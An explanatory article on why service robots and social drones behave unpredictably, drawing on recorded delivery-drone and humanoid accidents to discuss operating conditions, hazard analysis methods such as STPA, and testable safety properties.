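# Social drones and service robots with unpredictable behaviour: forecasting, bounding and verifying what they do

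## What social drones and service robots are, and why their actions are hard to forecast

A service robot does useful tasks for people outside industrial production, such as vacuuming a flat, carrying linen through a hospital or bringing groceries along a pavement. A social drone, which some writers call a socio-drone, is an autonomous drone that operates in places where people live and move. Both work close to people who have not been trained to deal with them, and learned software determines more and more of their movements, so nobody can list in advance everything they will do. Someone still has to decide whether each one is safe enough to release.

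The official definition of a service robot is broader than the everyday one. ISO (2021), the international standards body, counts any robot that "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment", whether in personal or professional use. An earlier edition excluded industrial automation. The current one does not, as the International Federation of Robotics, the robot makers' association, points out in *World Robotics* (2025), so a self-driving cart in a car plant can now count as a service robot. The narrower sense suits the safety problem better because it leaves out factories, where the owner can train everyone who crosses the cart's path. The federation also separates consumer robots, which anyone can run, from professional ones, which need a trained operator. This distinction concerns only the operator, so a pavement delivery robot counts as professional even though the pedestrians it passes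 have no training.

The term "social drone" comes from *The Design of Social Drones* (2019), in which the designer Mehmet Aydın Baytaş and colleagues used it for autonomous drones that fly close to users or bystanders, as opposed to drones that have a remote pilot or fly over empty land. "Social" here refers to mutual influence rather than friendliness. In a follow-up, *Agent Archetypes for Human-Drone Interaction* (2020), Baytaş, La Delfa and colleagues compared the situation to a cat and a person in one room, where each changes how the other feels and acts over time. A drone in an inhabited space will affect the people there whether or not its designer planned for that, and a drone that does not respond to them may seem "antisocial". The researchers also conceded that the word "social" leads people to expect a mind.

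Delivery drones are the most visible example. Alphabet's Wing makes thousands of deliveries a day in six American cities, according to the *Los Angeles Times* in *Walmart delivery drones are set to touch down in Los Angeles* (2026). Amazon plans to serve 500 cities and towns by the end of 2026, according to ABC News' *Amazon will expand drone delivery to 500 US cities and towns* (2026). In research between 2015 and 2017, Mauro Avila Soto and colleagues used quadcopters, some on a leash and some flying free, to guide visually impaired people. In a Dairy Queen shop in Shanghai, a humanoid robot makes ice cream at its own workspace, about half as fast as a human worker, according to Yicai Global's *DQ Deploys Robot at 24-Hour Shop on Shanghai's Nanjing West Road* (2026).

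Humanoids are still a small part of the field. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that suppliers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, compared with almost 250,000 professional service robots of all kinds. Robots for care at home are even rarer. The federation's *Executive Summary WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025) reports 536 registered sales for 2024, and about 20 million sales of consumer robots overall that year, nearly all for household chores.

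### Physical ability and conduct around people

A robot has under-developed behaviour if it can move and sense but lacks reliable rules for acting around people, such as when to wait, yield, keep away or stop. For example, a hospital robot might treat a patient on crutches like a laundry bin, as an obstacle to clear by ten centimetres at full speed. Even though the robot never hits anyone, it makes the patient flinch, and the patient may fall.

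*A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues, 2023) defines a socially aware robot as one that detects people and puts their safety first, keeps disturbance and confusion low, shows where it intends to go, and settles conflicts considerately, even at the expense of its own task. The survey treats the first two properties as the minimum. It reports that most research stops short of settling conflicts, because that requires the robot to work out what people intend, and intentions depend on context. But waiting and yielding are mostly a matter of settling conflicts, as when two parties reach a doorway and one has to give way, so most research leaves out the problem that a robot in a corridor needs the most help with.

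A second research gap concerns robots doing tasks that involve no interaction with people. *The Secret Life of Robots* finds that researchers have paid only marginal attention to how these robots behave around people nearby. A floor cleaner or a delivery drone spends nearly all its working time on such tasks.

### From sensor to motor

Suppose a delivery robot is rolling down a hospital corridor when a nurse steps out of a doorway. Its cameras and laser scanner measure light and distance. From these measurements, perception software estimates that a person is two metres ahead and moving left. The policy is the software, often a trained neural network, that chooses the robot's next action based on what it senses. Here it chooses to slow down and pass on the right. A motion controller converts that choice into wheel speeds and corrects them many times a second. The motors turn the wheels, and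 the sensors measure the changed scene. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe the same loop and add that the scene keeps changing while the robot computes. The nurse is still walking, so a sensible choice can be out of date before the wheels carry it out.

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. It replaces the separate perception software, the policy and any planner that used to break an instruction into steps. The robot keeps its sensors and motors, and usually its motion controller. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe the technique as next-token prediction. The network continues a sequence of image and text fragments much as a chatbot continues a sentence, but the continuation encodes a movement.

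The advantage of using a single large network is that a robot can attempt "take the blue cup to room 12" without anyone having programmed cups or rooms. In the older chain, an engineer can pull up the estimate "person, two metres, moving left" and compare it with a video. In a single large network, whatever corresponds to that estimate is spread across many unlabelled numbers, so an assessor can't inspect it in the same way.

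### Where the unpredictability comes from

Developers choose the examples and the score that training improves, and training then adjusts the numbers in the robot's policy network until its outputs fit. Nobody writes down the resulting rule. The network may have learned to keep a metre away from people, or only from upright figures in blue uniforms. Both rules give identical results in every recording from the ward, but they differ when a visitor arrives in a wheelchair. Perlo and colleagues list badly specified goals and a lack of understanding of what things mean among the causes of accidental harm, and they imagine a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table. Reading the program code would not reveal either fault in advance.

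Many policies also select actions partly at random. The network either outputs probabilities for several actions, one of which is then drawn at random, or starts with random noise and refines it into a movement, so the same scene can produce different actions on two occasions. This randomness helps when there are several good ways to act. If half the human demonstrations pass an oncoming person on the left and half on the right, averaging them would steer the robot straight at the person, while a random draw picks one side and sticks to it. A developer can switch the randomness off and always take the most likely action. But when left and right are nearly tied, a slightly different shadow on the floor can change which one is chosen, so the robot may be hardly any easier for an observer to predict.

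Small errors can lead to larger ones. People who teach a robot by driving it tend to keep it in the middle of the corridor, so the recordings contain few views from five centimetres off the wall. If the robot later drifts towards the wall, its policy receives images unlike those it was trained on, makes more errors, and steers the robot further off course. The robot's own errors have then caused distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations a policy was trained or tested on and those it encounters in use.

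Changing conditions also make a robot's actions hard to forecast. Gao and colleagues note that a skill learned under one set of conditions may fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body changes. A network may recognise an unfamiliar cup without being able to work out how to grip it, and a photograph gives little information about weight or friction. Policies that work in simulation also often behave differently in the real world, a problem Perlo and colleagues discuss as the "reality gap". Even pre-programmed moves can have unexpected effects. HotNews.ro's *Un robot umanoid a scăpat de sub control într-un restaurant chinezesc* reports that a dancing humanoid knocked over tableware at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in California. According to the company, it was running its programmed routine but was closer to a table than usual.

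People are especially hard to predict because they respond to the robot. A pedestrian steps to the same side as the robot, then both correct. Children block its path to see what happens. Recordings of crowds without a robot contain none of these reactions, so a policy that predicts those recordings well may predict poorly when its own robot is present. People's habits also change as they get used to the robot. After a month of watching it stop for everyone, staff start to walk directly in front of it, at distances that did not occur in testing.

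A robot's behaviour can also change after it has been tested. An update that improves how a policy handles lifts can alter how it handles stairs, because both depend on the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Gao and colleagues therefore say that new weights need validation before release. They also describe memory that stores records or skills for later use without changing the weights, so two robots with the same version number can act differently. Perlo and colleagues regard continuous learning, where the system keeps changing in service, as a challenge to existing safety testing as a whole, because a test result applies only to the robot as it was when tested.

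Finally, it may be unclear whether a person or the robot's own policy is in control. The International Federation of Robotics reports that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often need a remote operator, and that users in care may even prefer limited autonomy. A remote operator has judgement that the policy lacks, but works with a narrow camera view and a delay. At a brisk walking pace of 1.5 metres a second, a robot covers 75 centimetres during half a second of lag. Mixed control also makes a robot's record harder to interpret. If operators step in whenever things look difficult, a clean record shows that the robot and its operators do well together, but not how the policy would perform when the connection drops.

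### What one error in a thousand amounts to

Suppose a robot makes one decision a second, and each decision is right with probability 0.999, independently of the others. That sounds dependable. An hour contains 3,600 decisions, and the chance that all of them are right is

$$0.999^{3600} \approx 0.027,$$

or about 2.7%. The robot has an even chance of making its first mistake within twelve minutes. To get through 99 hours in every 100 without an error, it would have to be wrong fewer than three times in a million decisions.

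The weak assumption here is that errors are independent. One second's camera image closely resembles the next, so a policy that misreads a glass door now will probably misread it a second later. If errors always came in runs of twenty, with the same average of one wrong decision in a thousand, an hour would contain 0.18 runs on average instead of 3.6 separate errors. About 84% of hours would then have no errors, provided the runs began at random. But the hours with errors would be more dangerous, because twenty wrong seconds in a row can be enough for a robot to crash through the door.

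Drift into unfamiliar states has the opposite effect. Suppose the robot is 99.9% reliable while it is on course but, as an extreme case, every decision after its first error is also wrong. The expected number of wrong decisions in one minute rises about thirtyfold, from 0.06 to 1.8, and while errors are still rare, the total grows roughly with the square of the running time. A developer who tests the policy on recorded images, one at a time, would measure 99.9% with or without this drift, so a per-decision score does not show how the robot will perform over an hour. Real robots fall somewhere between these two cases because they recover from many errors, and most wrong decisions hurt nobody.

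### Forecasting, anticipating and bounding

People may call a robot unpredictable for different reasons. A developer may be unable to forecast how often it acts badly. A bystander may be unable to anticipate its next move. An assessor judging whether the robot is safe enough to release may be unable to bound the worst it can do.

A robot's developer and the people near it may be able to predict different things about it. The programmer of a dancing humanoid can list every joint angle in the routine, while a diner at the next table doesn't know where the arm will go. Pedestrians can easily anticipate the turns of a delivery robot that signals each one, but its developer may still not know whether it will misjudge a kerb once a month or once a year.

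We can sometimes bound the worst a robot can do even when we can't forecast or anticipate its behaviour, because the bound need not depend on the policy. A 20-kilogram robot whose motors cannot drive it faster than one metre a second on a level floor can bring at most 10 joules of kinetic energy (half its mass times the square of its speed) to a collision, about what a one-kilogram bag of sugar has after a one-metre fall. That limit holds even if the network has learned the wrong rule, draws an unlucky action or is updated next month. But it depends on the physical conditions, and would not hold if the robot's brakes failed on a ramp.

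The same calculation is less reassuring for a delivery drone. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, Wing's smaller model weighs 11 pounds, carries up to 2.75 pounds and flies at up to 60 miles an hour. Fully loaded at top speed, it has about 2,200 joules of kinetic energy, as much as it would gain in a fall of 37 metres without air resistance. An assessor can work that out without seeing Wing's software, but the energy is too high to establish safety by itself, so the safety case must again depend on how often such a drone could strike someone.

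A robot's energy also doesn't measure the harm it can cause indirectly. A care robot too weak to bruise anyone can hand over the wrong pills, and a slow one can block a fire exit. The worst outcome here depends on what the robot can reach and who relies on it, so an assessor cannot bound that outcome from the robot's data sheet. The assessor also has to know where the robot will work and what people will ask it to do.

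## What went wrong in recorded accidents

In most recorded accidents, the robot was working in a setting its checks had not covered, or was running software that had changed since the last check. The records are fullest for delivery drones because the United States treats them as aircraft, so the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates their accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates their flights. Many of the records concern one model, Amazon's MK30, which takes off vertically on six propellers, cruises on wings and drops its parcel from about 13 feet. According to the FAA's *AMZ TPA Draft EA Appendix G*, it weighs about 78 pounds without a parcel, seven times as much as Wing's smaller drone.

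### Two drones that switched off in mid-air

On 16 December 2024, an MK30 delivery drone at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, dropped a parcel at a dummy house, flew back to its landing pad and began to land. At 217 feet it cut the power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. Neither fall hurt anyone. Without air resistance, a 78-pound drone that falls 217 feet would hit the ground in under four seconds with about 23,000 joules of energy, ten times that of a loaded Wing drone at top speed.

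Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, reports that Amazon had recently updated the drones' software in a way that made their lidar readings easier to disturb. Lidar measures height by bouncing laser pulses off the ground. False readings then indicated that the ground was directly beneath the drone, so the control software registered a landing and switched off the motors, as it should after a real landing.

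Sources disagree about what disturbed the lidar. Claims Journal cites light rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's finding on one of the two drones, which attributes the accident to a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update and doesn't mention rain. Amazon later said that dust at its Phoenix site could also, in very rare cases, corrupt altitude data. Flying the updated drone in wet weather therefore might not have exposed the fault. A safer test, whatever the supposed cause, would have been to feed the landing software a false ground reading at 200 feet and check whether the propellers kept turning.

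The previous model, the MK27, would probably have passed that test. It had a lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs under the body that push in on touchdown. Its software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors indicated one, so with both switches unpressed it would have rejected the lidar's reading. Amazon left the switches off the MK30, perhaps because the new model only drops parcels in customers' backyards, while the MK27 was designed to land there.

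Amazon called this account misleading. Its spokesperson said that it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident, that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that the MK30 is safer than earlier models. But Amazon's own fix, which the FAA approved in March 2025, combined several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading could not cause a crash, and the voting had offered much the same protection. Nobody can test whether the switches would have prevented the accident, and the update might have disrupted the voting too.

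Two identical drones with the same update can easily fail for the same reason on the same morning. If each flight had a one-in-10,000 chance of failure and the failures were independent, the chance of two given flights both failing would be one in 100 million. That figure doesn't apply when the drones share a fault. An assessor therefore can't treat the second drone as a spare for the first, or count a hundred flights in one morning's weather as a hundred independent tests. But the first failure is also a warning about every other drone in the fleet, which helps only if somebody acts on it.

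### A crane that went up after the morning check

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, and nobody acted on the first collision in time to prevent the second. Amazon's ground crews scanned the area around the delivery centre from rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the board's records, the crews found no obstructions at about 06:58 that day. A mobile crane had arrived at a nearby job at 05:30, but its crew didn't raise it until between 07:30 and 08:00. At 09:49, an MK30 flying its planned route at about 200 feet hit the boom. The crane operator put the top of the boom at 197 feet and the impacts at 150 to 165 feet. The operator was still looking into the first collision when the second drone hit the crane.

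With about five hours between scans, an obstacle that goes up at a random moment stands for about two and a half hours, on average, before the next scan. More frequent scans would shorten that time, and requiring building sites to give notice could remove it. Flying higher would be a limited help, because this crane could reach 300 feet and the FAA appendix, written for another Amazon site, expects outbound flights at 180 to 279 feet.

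The second collision was much easier to prevent. The first drone's data stopped at 09:49:03, and the second drone left the delivery centre more than seven minutes later, at 09:56:25, according to its NTSB Reports entry. A rule that holds all departures when a drone on the same route loses contact would have kept the second drone on the ground, even if nobody at Amazon yet knew about the crane. The rule would also delay some parcels whenever a radio link fails.

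Two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane within minutes of each other. Amazon said its internal review had found no problem with the drones or their technology, and it added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes, according to Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*. It planned to resume deliveries two days after the collisions, before investigators had established a cause. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, told the FAA that two crashes into one obstacle in such a short time pointed to a systemic problem.

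Both may be right. If an MK30 in cruise only has to follow a route that people have surveyed, these two drones did so, and the error was to assume that a survey from 07:00 was still valid at 10:00. But WSVN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood* reports that Amazon also advertises a perception system that steers round obstacles missing from satellite images, such as trampolines and clotheslines. The boom of a 275-ton crane is much larger than a clothesline. The FAA appendix mentions collision avoidance during flight only for other aircraft and drones. An assessor would have to ask which obstacles the drone can detect in each part of the flight, because people have to look out for the rest.

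### Cables above backyards

On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone in Waco, Texas, was climbing away after dropping a parcel in a backyard when a propeller caught in a thin internet cable. The motors shut down and the drone came down under control, according to The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable*. Amazon calls this a "safe contingent landing", an automatic descent for situations the drone cannot handle. The FAA opened an inquiry, but the NTSB classed the incident as a "non-action event" and did not investigate.

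A year and two days later, an MK30 delivered a bottle of shampoo in Huntington Woods, near Detroit, then climbed into a fibre-optic cable and lost a propeller. It wobbled out of control and crashed onto a neighbour's garage. It also caught in power lines, and the electricity company had to briefly cut power to a house to remove it, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. The customer, Jim Brennan, saw the collision coming and, according to Mint, recalled realising, "It's going to come up under that wire." By the end of November, both the FAA and the NTSB were investigating, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*.

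Michael Healander, whose company Airspace Link coordinates drone traffic, told WXYZ that maps of some low-altitude locations are not good enough and that the remedy is probably more detection on the aircraft (*Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*). A cheaper remedy may be for the drone to climb back up the column of air it came down through, as accurately as the wind allows. Each drone had got below its cable without touching it, so that column was clear, and the drone would need neither a map of the wire nor a camera that can see it.

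The Waco drone did little damage, so it attracted little official attention. But it hit the same kind of obstacle as the Huntington Woods drone, at the same point in the delivery. An operator that grouped its incidents by mechanism instead of damage would have had a year to test climbs beneath wires.

### Crashes per delivery

Amazon says that its drones fly nearly 6,000 times a day and have delivered hundreds of thousands of parcels in 2026. Press reports describe at least two crashes in its delivery areas that year. One was the Huntington Woods crash. In the other, on 4 February, an MK30 in vertical flight hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, only weeks after deliveries began there, according to BGR's *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building* (2026). If "hundreds of thousands" means between 200,000 and 900,000, two crashes amount to one per 100,000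 to 450,000 deliveries. At 6,000 flights a day, that rate would produce a crash every two and a half to eleven weeks. At Amazon's target of 500 million parcels a year, it would produce between 1,100 and 5,000 crashes annually.

These figures are rough because they rest on only two crashes. The long-run average for a similar period could plausibly be anything from a quarter of a crash to seven. The count may also be too low. People familiar with the programme told WXYZ that the Huntington Woods emergency was not Amazon's first in Michigan, but Amazon has not confirmed this. Operators also have to report an incident to the FAA only if it causes serious injury or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone.

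What counts as a crash is disputed. Amazon said of the Waco incident, "This was not a crash," and said that the drone in Huntington Woods had "landed on a resident's garage". Anyone comparing two operators' crash rates would first have to establish what each one counts as a crash.

### Working robots in the wrong place

The most serious drone injury among these cases involved a drone weighing about one kilogram. On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements prepared 500 small drones for a light show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five drones failed to accept their launch data, so the crew worked through the Wi-Fi faults and then restarted all the drones. All but two showed green, and the crew removed those two. But nobody had sent the drones the file with their final flight paths, and the show's layout was seven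 degrees out of alignment. The drones collided as they moved into their first formation. One flew towards the audience and seriously injured a child, hitting the child in the face and chest.

A seven-degree rotation shifts a drone by 12 metres when it is 100 metres from the centre of rotation. The same error brought the geofence, the virtual boundary that should keep the drones away from people, too close to the audience, and the crew had also set the fence to 5 metres instead of the company's usual 1. The green lights showed only that each drone was working, not that it had the right plan or that the plan was in the right place. A crew can check both before take-off by comparing the file on the drones with the intended one and the layout with a surveyed mark. Sky Elements has since proposed more time on site and a senior pilot on call to verify each step.

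The dancing humanoid at the Haidilao restaurant in Cupertino was also working as designed, if its owner is right. Haidilao said the robot was "not malfunctioning or out of control", in a statement quoted by ThePrint. According to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*, the company said the robot stood so near the table because a guest had asked for that. VnExpress' *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* adds an employee's explanation that someone had accidentally set off a more vigorous dance.

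The two explanations are compatible. The robot started a routine that is harmless on an open floor but dangerous at arm's length from a pot of boiling broth. Haidilao could have had the robot measure the free space around it and not start dancing if anything was within reach of its arms. That check would work for either dance, and it wouldn't rely on a waiter remembering a rule while a guest is asking for a closer look.

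On 1 June 2026 a humanoid performing martial-arts moves at an amusement venue in Xinjiang, China, kicked a boy in the abdomen. He was not seriously hurt. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as probably a Unitree G1, notes that children stood near it without clear barriers, and lists the cause as not established. The G1 weighs about 70 pounds and its joints can produce more than 100 newton metres of torque, figures that Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, takes from another outlet. The robot may have followed its routine correctly, drifted, or carried out a remote operator's mistaken command. In all three cases, a rope would have protected the boy if it had been set further out than the robot could kick or travel before somebody stopped it. Commentators later called for such buffer zones, according to TVB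 News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026).

### Stopping, falling and getting up

In Cupertino, the robot kept dancing for about a minute after it hit the table. One employee grabbed it from behind while trying to open its control app on a phone. Two more joined in, and all three had to duck under its sauce-covered hands. They finally held it by a strap at its neck, according to The American Bazaar, which suggests that the robot may have had a kill switch that the staff did not know how to use. A restaurant can check in advance whether its staff can stop a robot by starting the routine, asking a waiter who has never handled the robot to stop it, and timing how long that takes.

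A stop control also needs a safe state to switch to. A two-legged robot, for example, falls over when it loses power. When the drones began to collide in Orlando, the pilot judged that pausing the show and recovering the remaining aircraft would endanger the audience more than letting them finish, and those aircraft landed without further trouble.

A robot that has fallen can injure people as it tries to get up. In a video that Futurism describes, a Unitree G1 lost its balance in front of a crowd in China, and a man who seems to have been its operator tried to catch it. On the ground, the robot thrashed its limbs and hit him in the nose, leaving him bleeding. Eren Chen, who shared the video and claims to work for Booster Robotics, another robot maker, said Unitree's training had taught the robot to do whatever it takes to stand up.

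Chen's explanation is plausible, though it comes from a possible competitor. Training that rewards standing up quickly, with no penalty for hitting someone, would not discourage wild kicks. In other videos, fallen G1s often thrash. At a school sports day in Xinjiang in May 2026, a robot tripped and then kicked out at the performers around it, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026). A test that counts only how often the robot gets back on its feet would reward the movement that hurt the man. Developers could push the robot over many times, on different floors, beside a padded dummy with force sensors, and measure the force of any impacts.

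Drones also make dangerous recovery movements. In February 2025 Amazon tested the MK30's contingency landing at a test range in Pendleton by placing a cart in the delivery area and flying another drone above the MK30. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the MK30 detected the drone overhead and descended as intended, but struck the cart on the way down. It came to rest on the ground, then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. Amazon reported no mechanical fault before the accident. Nine months later, the Waco drone relied on the same manoeuvre above a customer's backyard.

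### Harm without contact

A woman in Macau needed hospital treatment after a humanoid robot startled her without touching her. According to the police account in CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot*, she was looking at her phone on an evening walk when she noticed the robot behind her. She shouted that it was making her heart race, and she felt unwell. She had no injuries and has since gone home.

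Limits on force or speed would not have prevented this incident, and neither would a better control policy, because a man in his fifties was operating the robot. He said he was testing it before using it to promote his business, and the police reminded him to avoid alarming passers-by. The robot would have passed a collision test. To avoid the problem, he would have had to test the robot by walking it up behind volunteers who were not expecting it, or make a rule that it approaches people only from the front. An accident count that requires an injury or physical contact would not include the woman.

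### What the records leave out

Most of the evidence about humanoids comes from videos that spread because they were funny or alarming. These leave out robots that dance for a year without touching anyone, and robots that bruise a cleaner in a storeroom where nobody is filming. Videos can therefore show that a type of accident happens, but not how common it is. Hours of use are mostly unknown too, and sales figures are no substitute, because a robot that works ten hours every day has seventy times the exposure of one that performs for one hour a week.

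Incident registers are useful, but they have the same weaknesses as their sources. The AI Incident Database entry on the kicked boy is based on five press reports. The OECD's *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California* (2026), part of an incident monitor that uses AI-generated summaries, treats the Cupertino dance as a sign of "a malfunction or failure to control the AI system", but the owner denies both. A count of malfunctions in that register would therefore include a disputed interpretation of a video.

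The Machine Record, a public register of incidents with commercial robots, relies less on press coverage because it also uses documents from regulators and courts. A news story needs two independent sources, but one official document is enough. The entry *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* is based on a record from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. In February 2019 an employee who was troubleshooting a laser stepped into the machine and closed its interlocked door, and the robot arm ruptured the employee's intestines. This incident entered the register without a viral video, but workplace records are about workers, so they would not normally cover a restaurant customer in Cupertino or a child at a show.

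Near misses are even harder to find. Futurism also reports a whistleblower's warning that Figure AI's humanoid robots were strong enough to crush a skull. The whistleblower said one had narrowly missed an employee when it punched a gash into a steel refrigerator door. An aviation-style reporting rule based on injury or property damage might not have covered that event, even though the robot could have killed someone.

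The records also contain little about the robots that are hardest to forecast. CBS News notes that fully automated humanoids are still rare in public. Among the humanoid cases here, only the thrashing after a fall points clearly to learned behaviour, and the person who explained it may work for a rival. The lack of accidents in which a learned policy did something truly strange may reflect how few such robots have worked among the public.

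## Setting the operating conditions and the tolerable risk

An engineer can't list everything a robot might do, but can list where it will work, how people there could be harmed and how rare each kind of harm has to be, and then derive a few testable properties. The first step is to set the operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. These are the places, people, weather, tasks and speeds for which the developer argues that the robot is safe.

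The operating conditions determine which properties matter. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes a waist-high robot that sucks up cigarette butts and bottle caps from a public lawn in Munich. Because people use the lawn, the robot must at least stop before it touches anyone. The same robot might not need that property in a locked garden.

### Two invented robots

Suppose a restaurant wants a humanoid host that greets guests at the door, walks them to their table and returns. The robot has two legs, weighs 30 kg and stands 1.3 metres tall, with its centre of gravity 0.7 metres above the floor. Its operating conditions limit it to one restaurant with dry, level tiles, normal lighting and aisles at least 1.5 metres wide. Up to 60 guests of any age may be present, none of them trained. The robot walks at up to 0.8 metres a second and does not carry food or dance. It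 works ten hours a day, 350 days a year, for a total of 3,500 hours a year.

A museum wants a drone that uses sound to guide visually impaired visitors, one at a time. The drone weighs 1 kilogram, measures 40 centimetres across and has a cage around its propellers. It flies in three galleries of 200 square metres, one of which opens onto a staircase. The windows stay shut, and each gallery holds at most 20 visitors. The drone flies 1,500 hours a year, at up to 1 metre a second and no higher than 2.5 metres. The person it guides gets a five-minute introduction, and the other visitors get none.

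Excluding a behaviour from the operating conditions also reduces testing. A "no dancing" condition removes the need to test the host robot's dances beside a pot of broth, but only if nobody in the restaurant can start one. The developer therefore has to delete or lock the dance routines.

### Hazards with and without a broken part

Engineers traditionally look for hazards part by part. In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list how each component can fail and trace the consequences. If one of the host's knee motors loses power, for example, the leg buckles and the robot may fall on a guest. The engineer can look up how often such motors fail and estimate how often the host will fall for that reason. This works well for motors and cables but less well for software, which doesn't wear out and can cause an accident while doing exactly what its programmers specified.

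*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines on touchdown. The sensors on its legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this would happen, but nobody had put it into the software requirements, so the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface even though no component had failed. Amazon's drones fell in Oregon 25 years later for much the same reason.

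System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method the handbook teaches, treats safety as a problem of control. It has four steps:

1. The engineer names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. The engineer draws the system as a set of control loops, showing who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, the engineer looks for situations in which it could cause harm.
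4. The engineer works out why each of those situations could arise.

Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Applied to the host's command to stop walking, they might produce this table:

| How the command goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A toddler crouches below the camera's view and the host keeps walking |
| Giving it causes harm | The host stops dead while a waiter with hot soup is close behind |
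| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The host starts to brake when a guest is only 20 centimetres away |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The host stays in a fire exit after the alarm has sounded |

The waiter with the soup is in danger even if the host stops exactly as designed, because the host has no rear sensor to detect who is following it. Adding one would help, and so would stopping more gently whenever there is enough room ahead. An engineer who only checked the existing parts for failures could easily miss both remedies, because the missing sensor isn't among those parts.

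Researchers disagree about how much STPA adds to older methods. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes the older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. But Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and an older method to the same forward collision avoidance system and got similar results. The cost claim is also doubtful for robots. *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024), which applies STPA to a robot that assists patients, notes that engineers have to tailor the analysis to each task and consider more variables than with traditional methods.

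An engineer who counts "sends the wrong command" as a software failure will find much of what they would find with STPA, which may explain the similar results. The host's developer has good reason to use both methods, because STPA is more likely to identify the case of the waiter and only the component analysis leads to a failure rate for the knee.

### From a hazard to a testable property

Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the whole system that, in worst-case surroundings, leads to a loss. "The motor fails" is a cause, not a hazard, and "the host behaves unsafely" is circular. They recommend listing at most about seven to ten hazards, because reviewers struggle to see what is missing from a longer list. The engineer inverts each hazard to get a constraint, so "the host walks into a person" becomes "the host must not walk into a person".

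That still isn't something a tester can check. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by Germany's statutory accident insurers of the main standard for machine safety controls, lists what designers must specify for every safety function. This includes the event that triggers it, the required reaction, the permitted response time, what happens if the power fails, and which function has priority when two conflict. With some of those details filled in, three hazards for each robot might look like this:

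| Robot | Hazard | Testable property |
|---|---|---|
| Host | It falls within reach of a person | It stays upright when a tester pushes its chest with 40 newtons for half a second, from any direction |
| Host | It walks into a person | When someone steps into its path one metre ahead and stands still, it stops at least 20 centimetres away |
| Host | It reaches over a table with hot food | No part of it comes within 30 centimetres of a table's edge, whatever the command |
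| Drone | It drops onto a person from a height | It never rises above 2.5 metres, even if one height sensor gives a false reading |
| Drone | A spinning propeller touches a person | A probe the size of a child's finger cannot reach a propeller from any side |
| Drone | It leads its visitor towards the stairs | It never guides the visitor within one metre of the top step, and if it loses its position it tells the visitor to stop within one second |

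Each property covers only part of its hazard. A host that passes the push test can still trip over a handbag, and *Humanoid Factors* (2026) calls gravity the defining operational risk for humanoids, which use energy to stay balanced even when idle. The stopping test uses a person who stands still, so it does not cover a running child. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft revision of the service-robot standard ISO 13482, warns that standard figures for how fast people approach a machine may not suit children and elderly people. The draft covers machines like the host but excludes flying robots, so the museum has to find safety requirements for those elsewhere.

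### Situations nobody has listed

A robot with no faults can still cause harm if its sensors or software aren't good enough for a situation. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) deals with this problem in cars. It covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but not deliberate abuse. For the host, a child hanging from its arm would be foreseeable misuse, while a guest pouring broth into its neck joint would be abuse.

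The standard sorts situations into four areas by whether engineers know about them and whether they are safe. An adult who crosses two metres ahead of the host is a known, safe situation. A child who runs out from behind a booth is a known, unsafe situation until the developer has found a remedy. An unknown situation may also be safe, such as a guest in a bear costume whom nobody expected but the host recognises as a person. The fourth area contains unknown, unsafe situations, such as a mirrored wall in which the host sees a clear aisle that isn't there. According to Ansys' *What is SOTIF*, a guide from a simulation software company, the priority is to discover these situations, which moves them into the known area.

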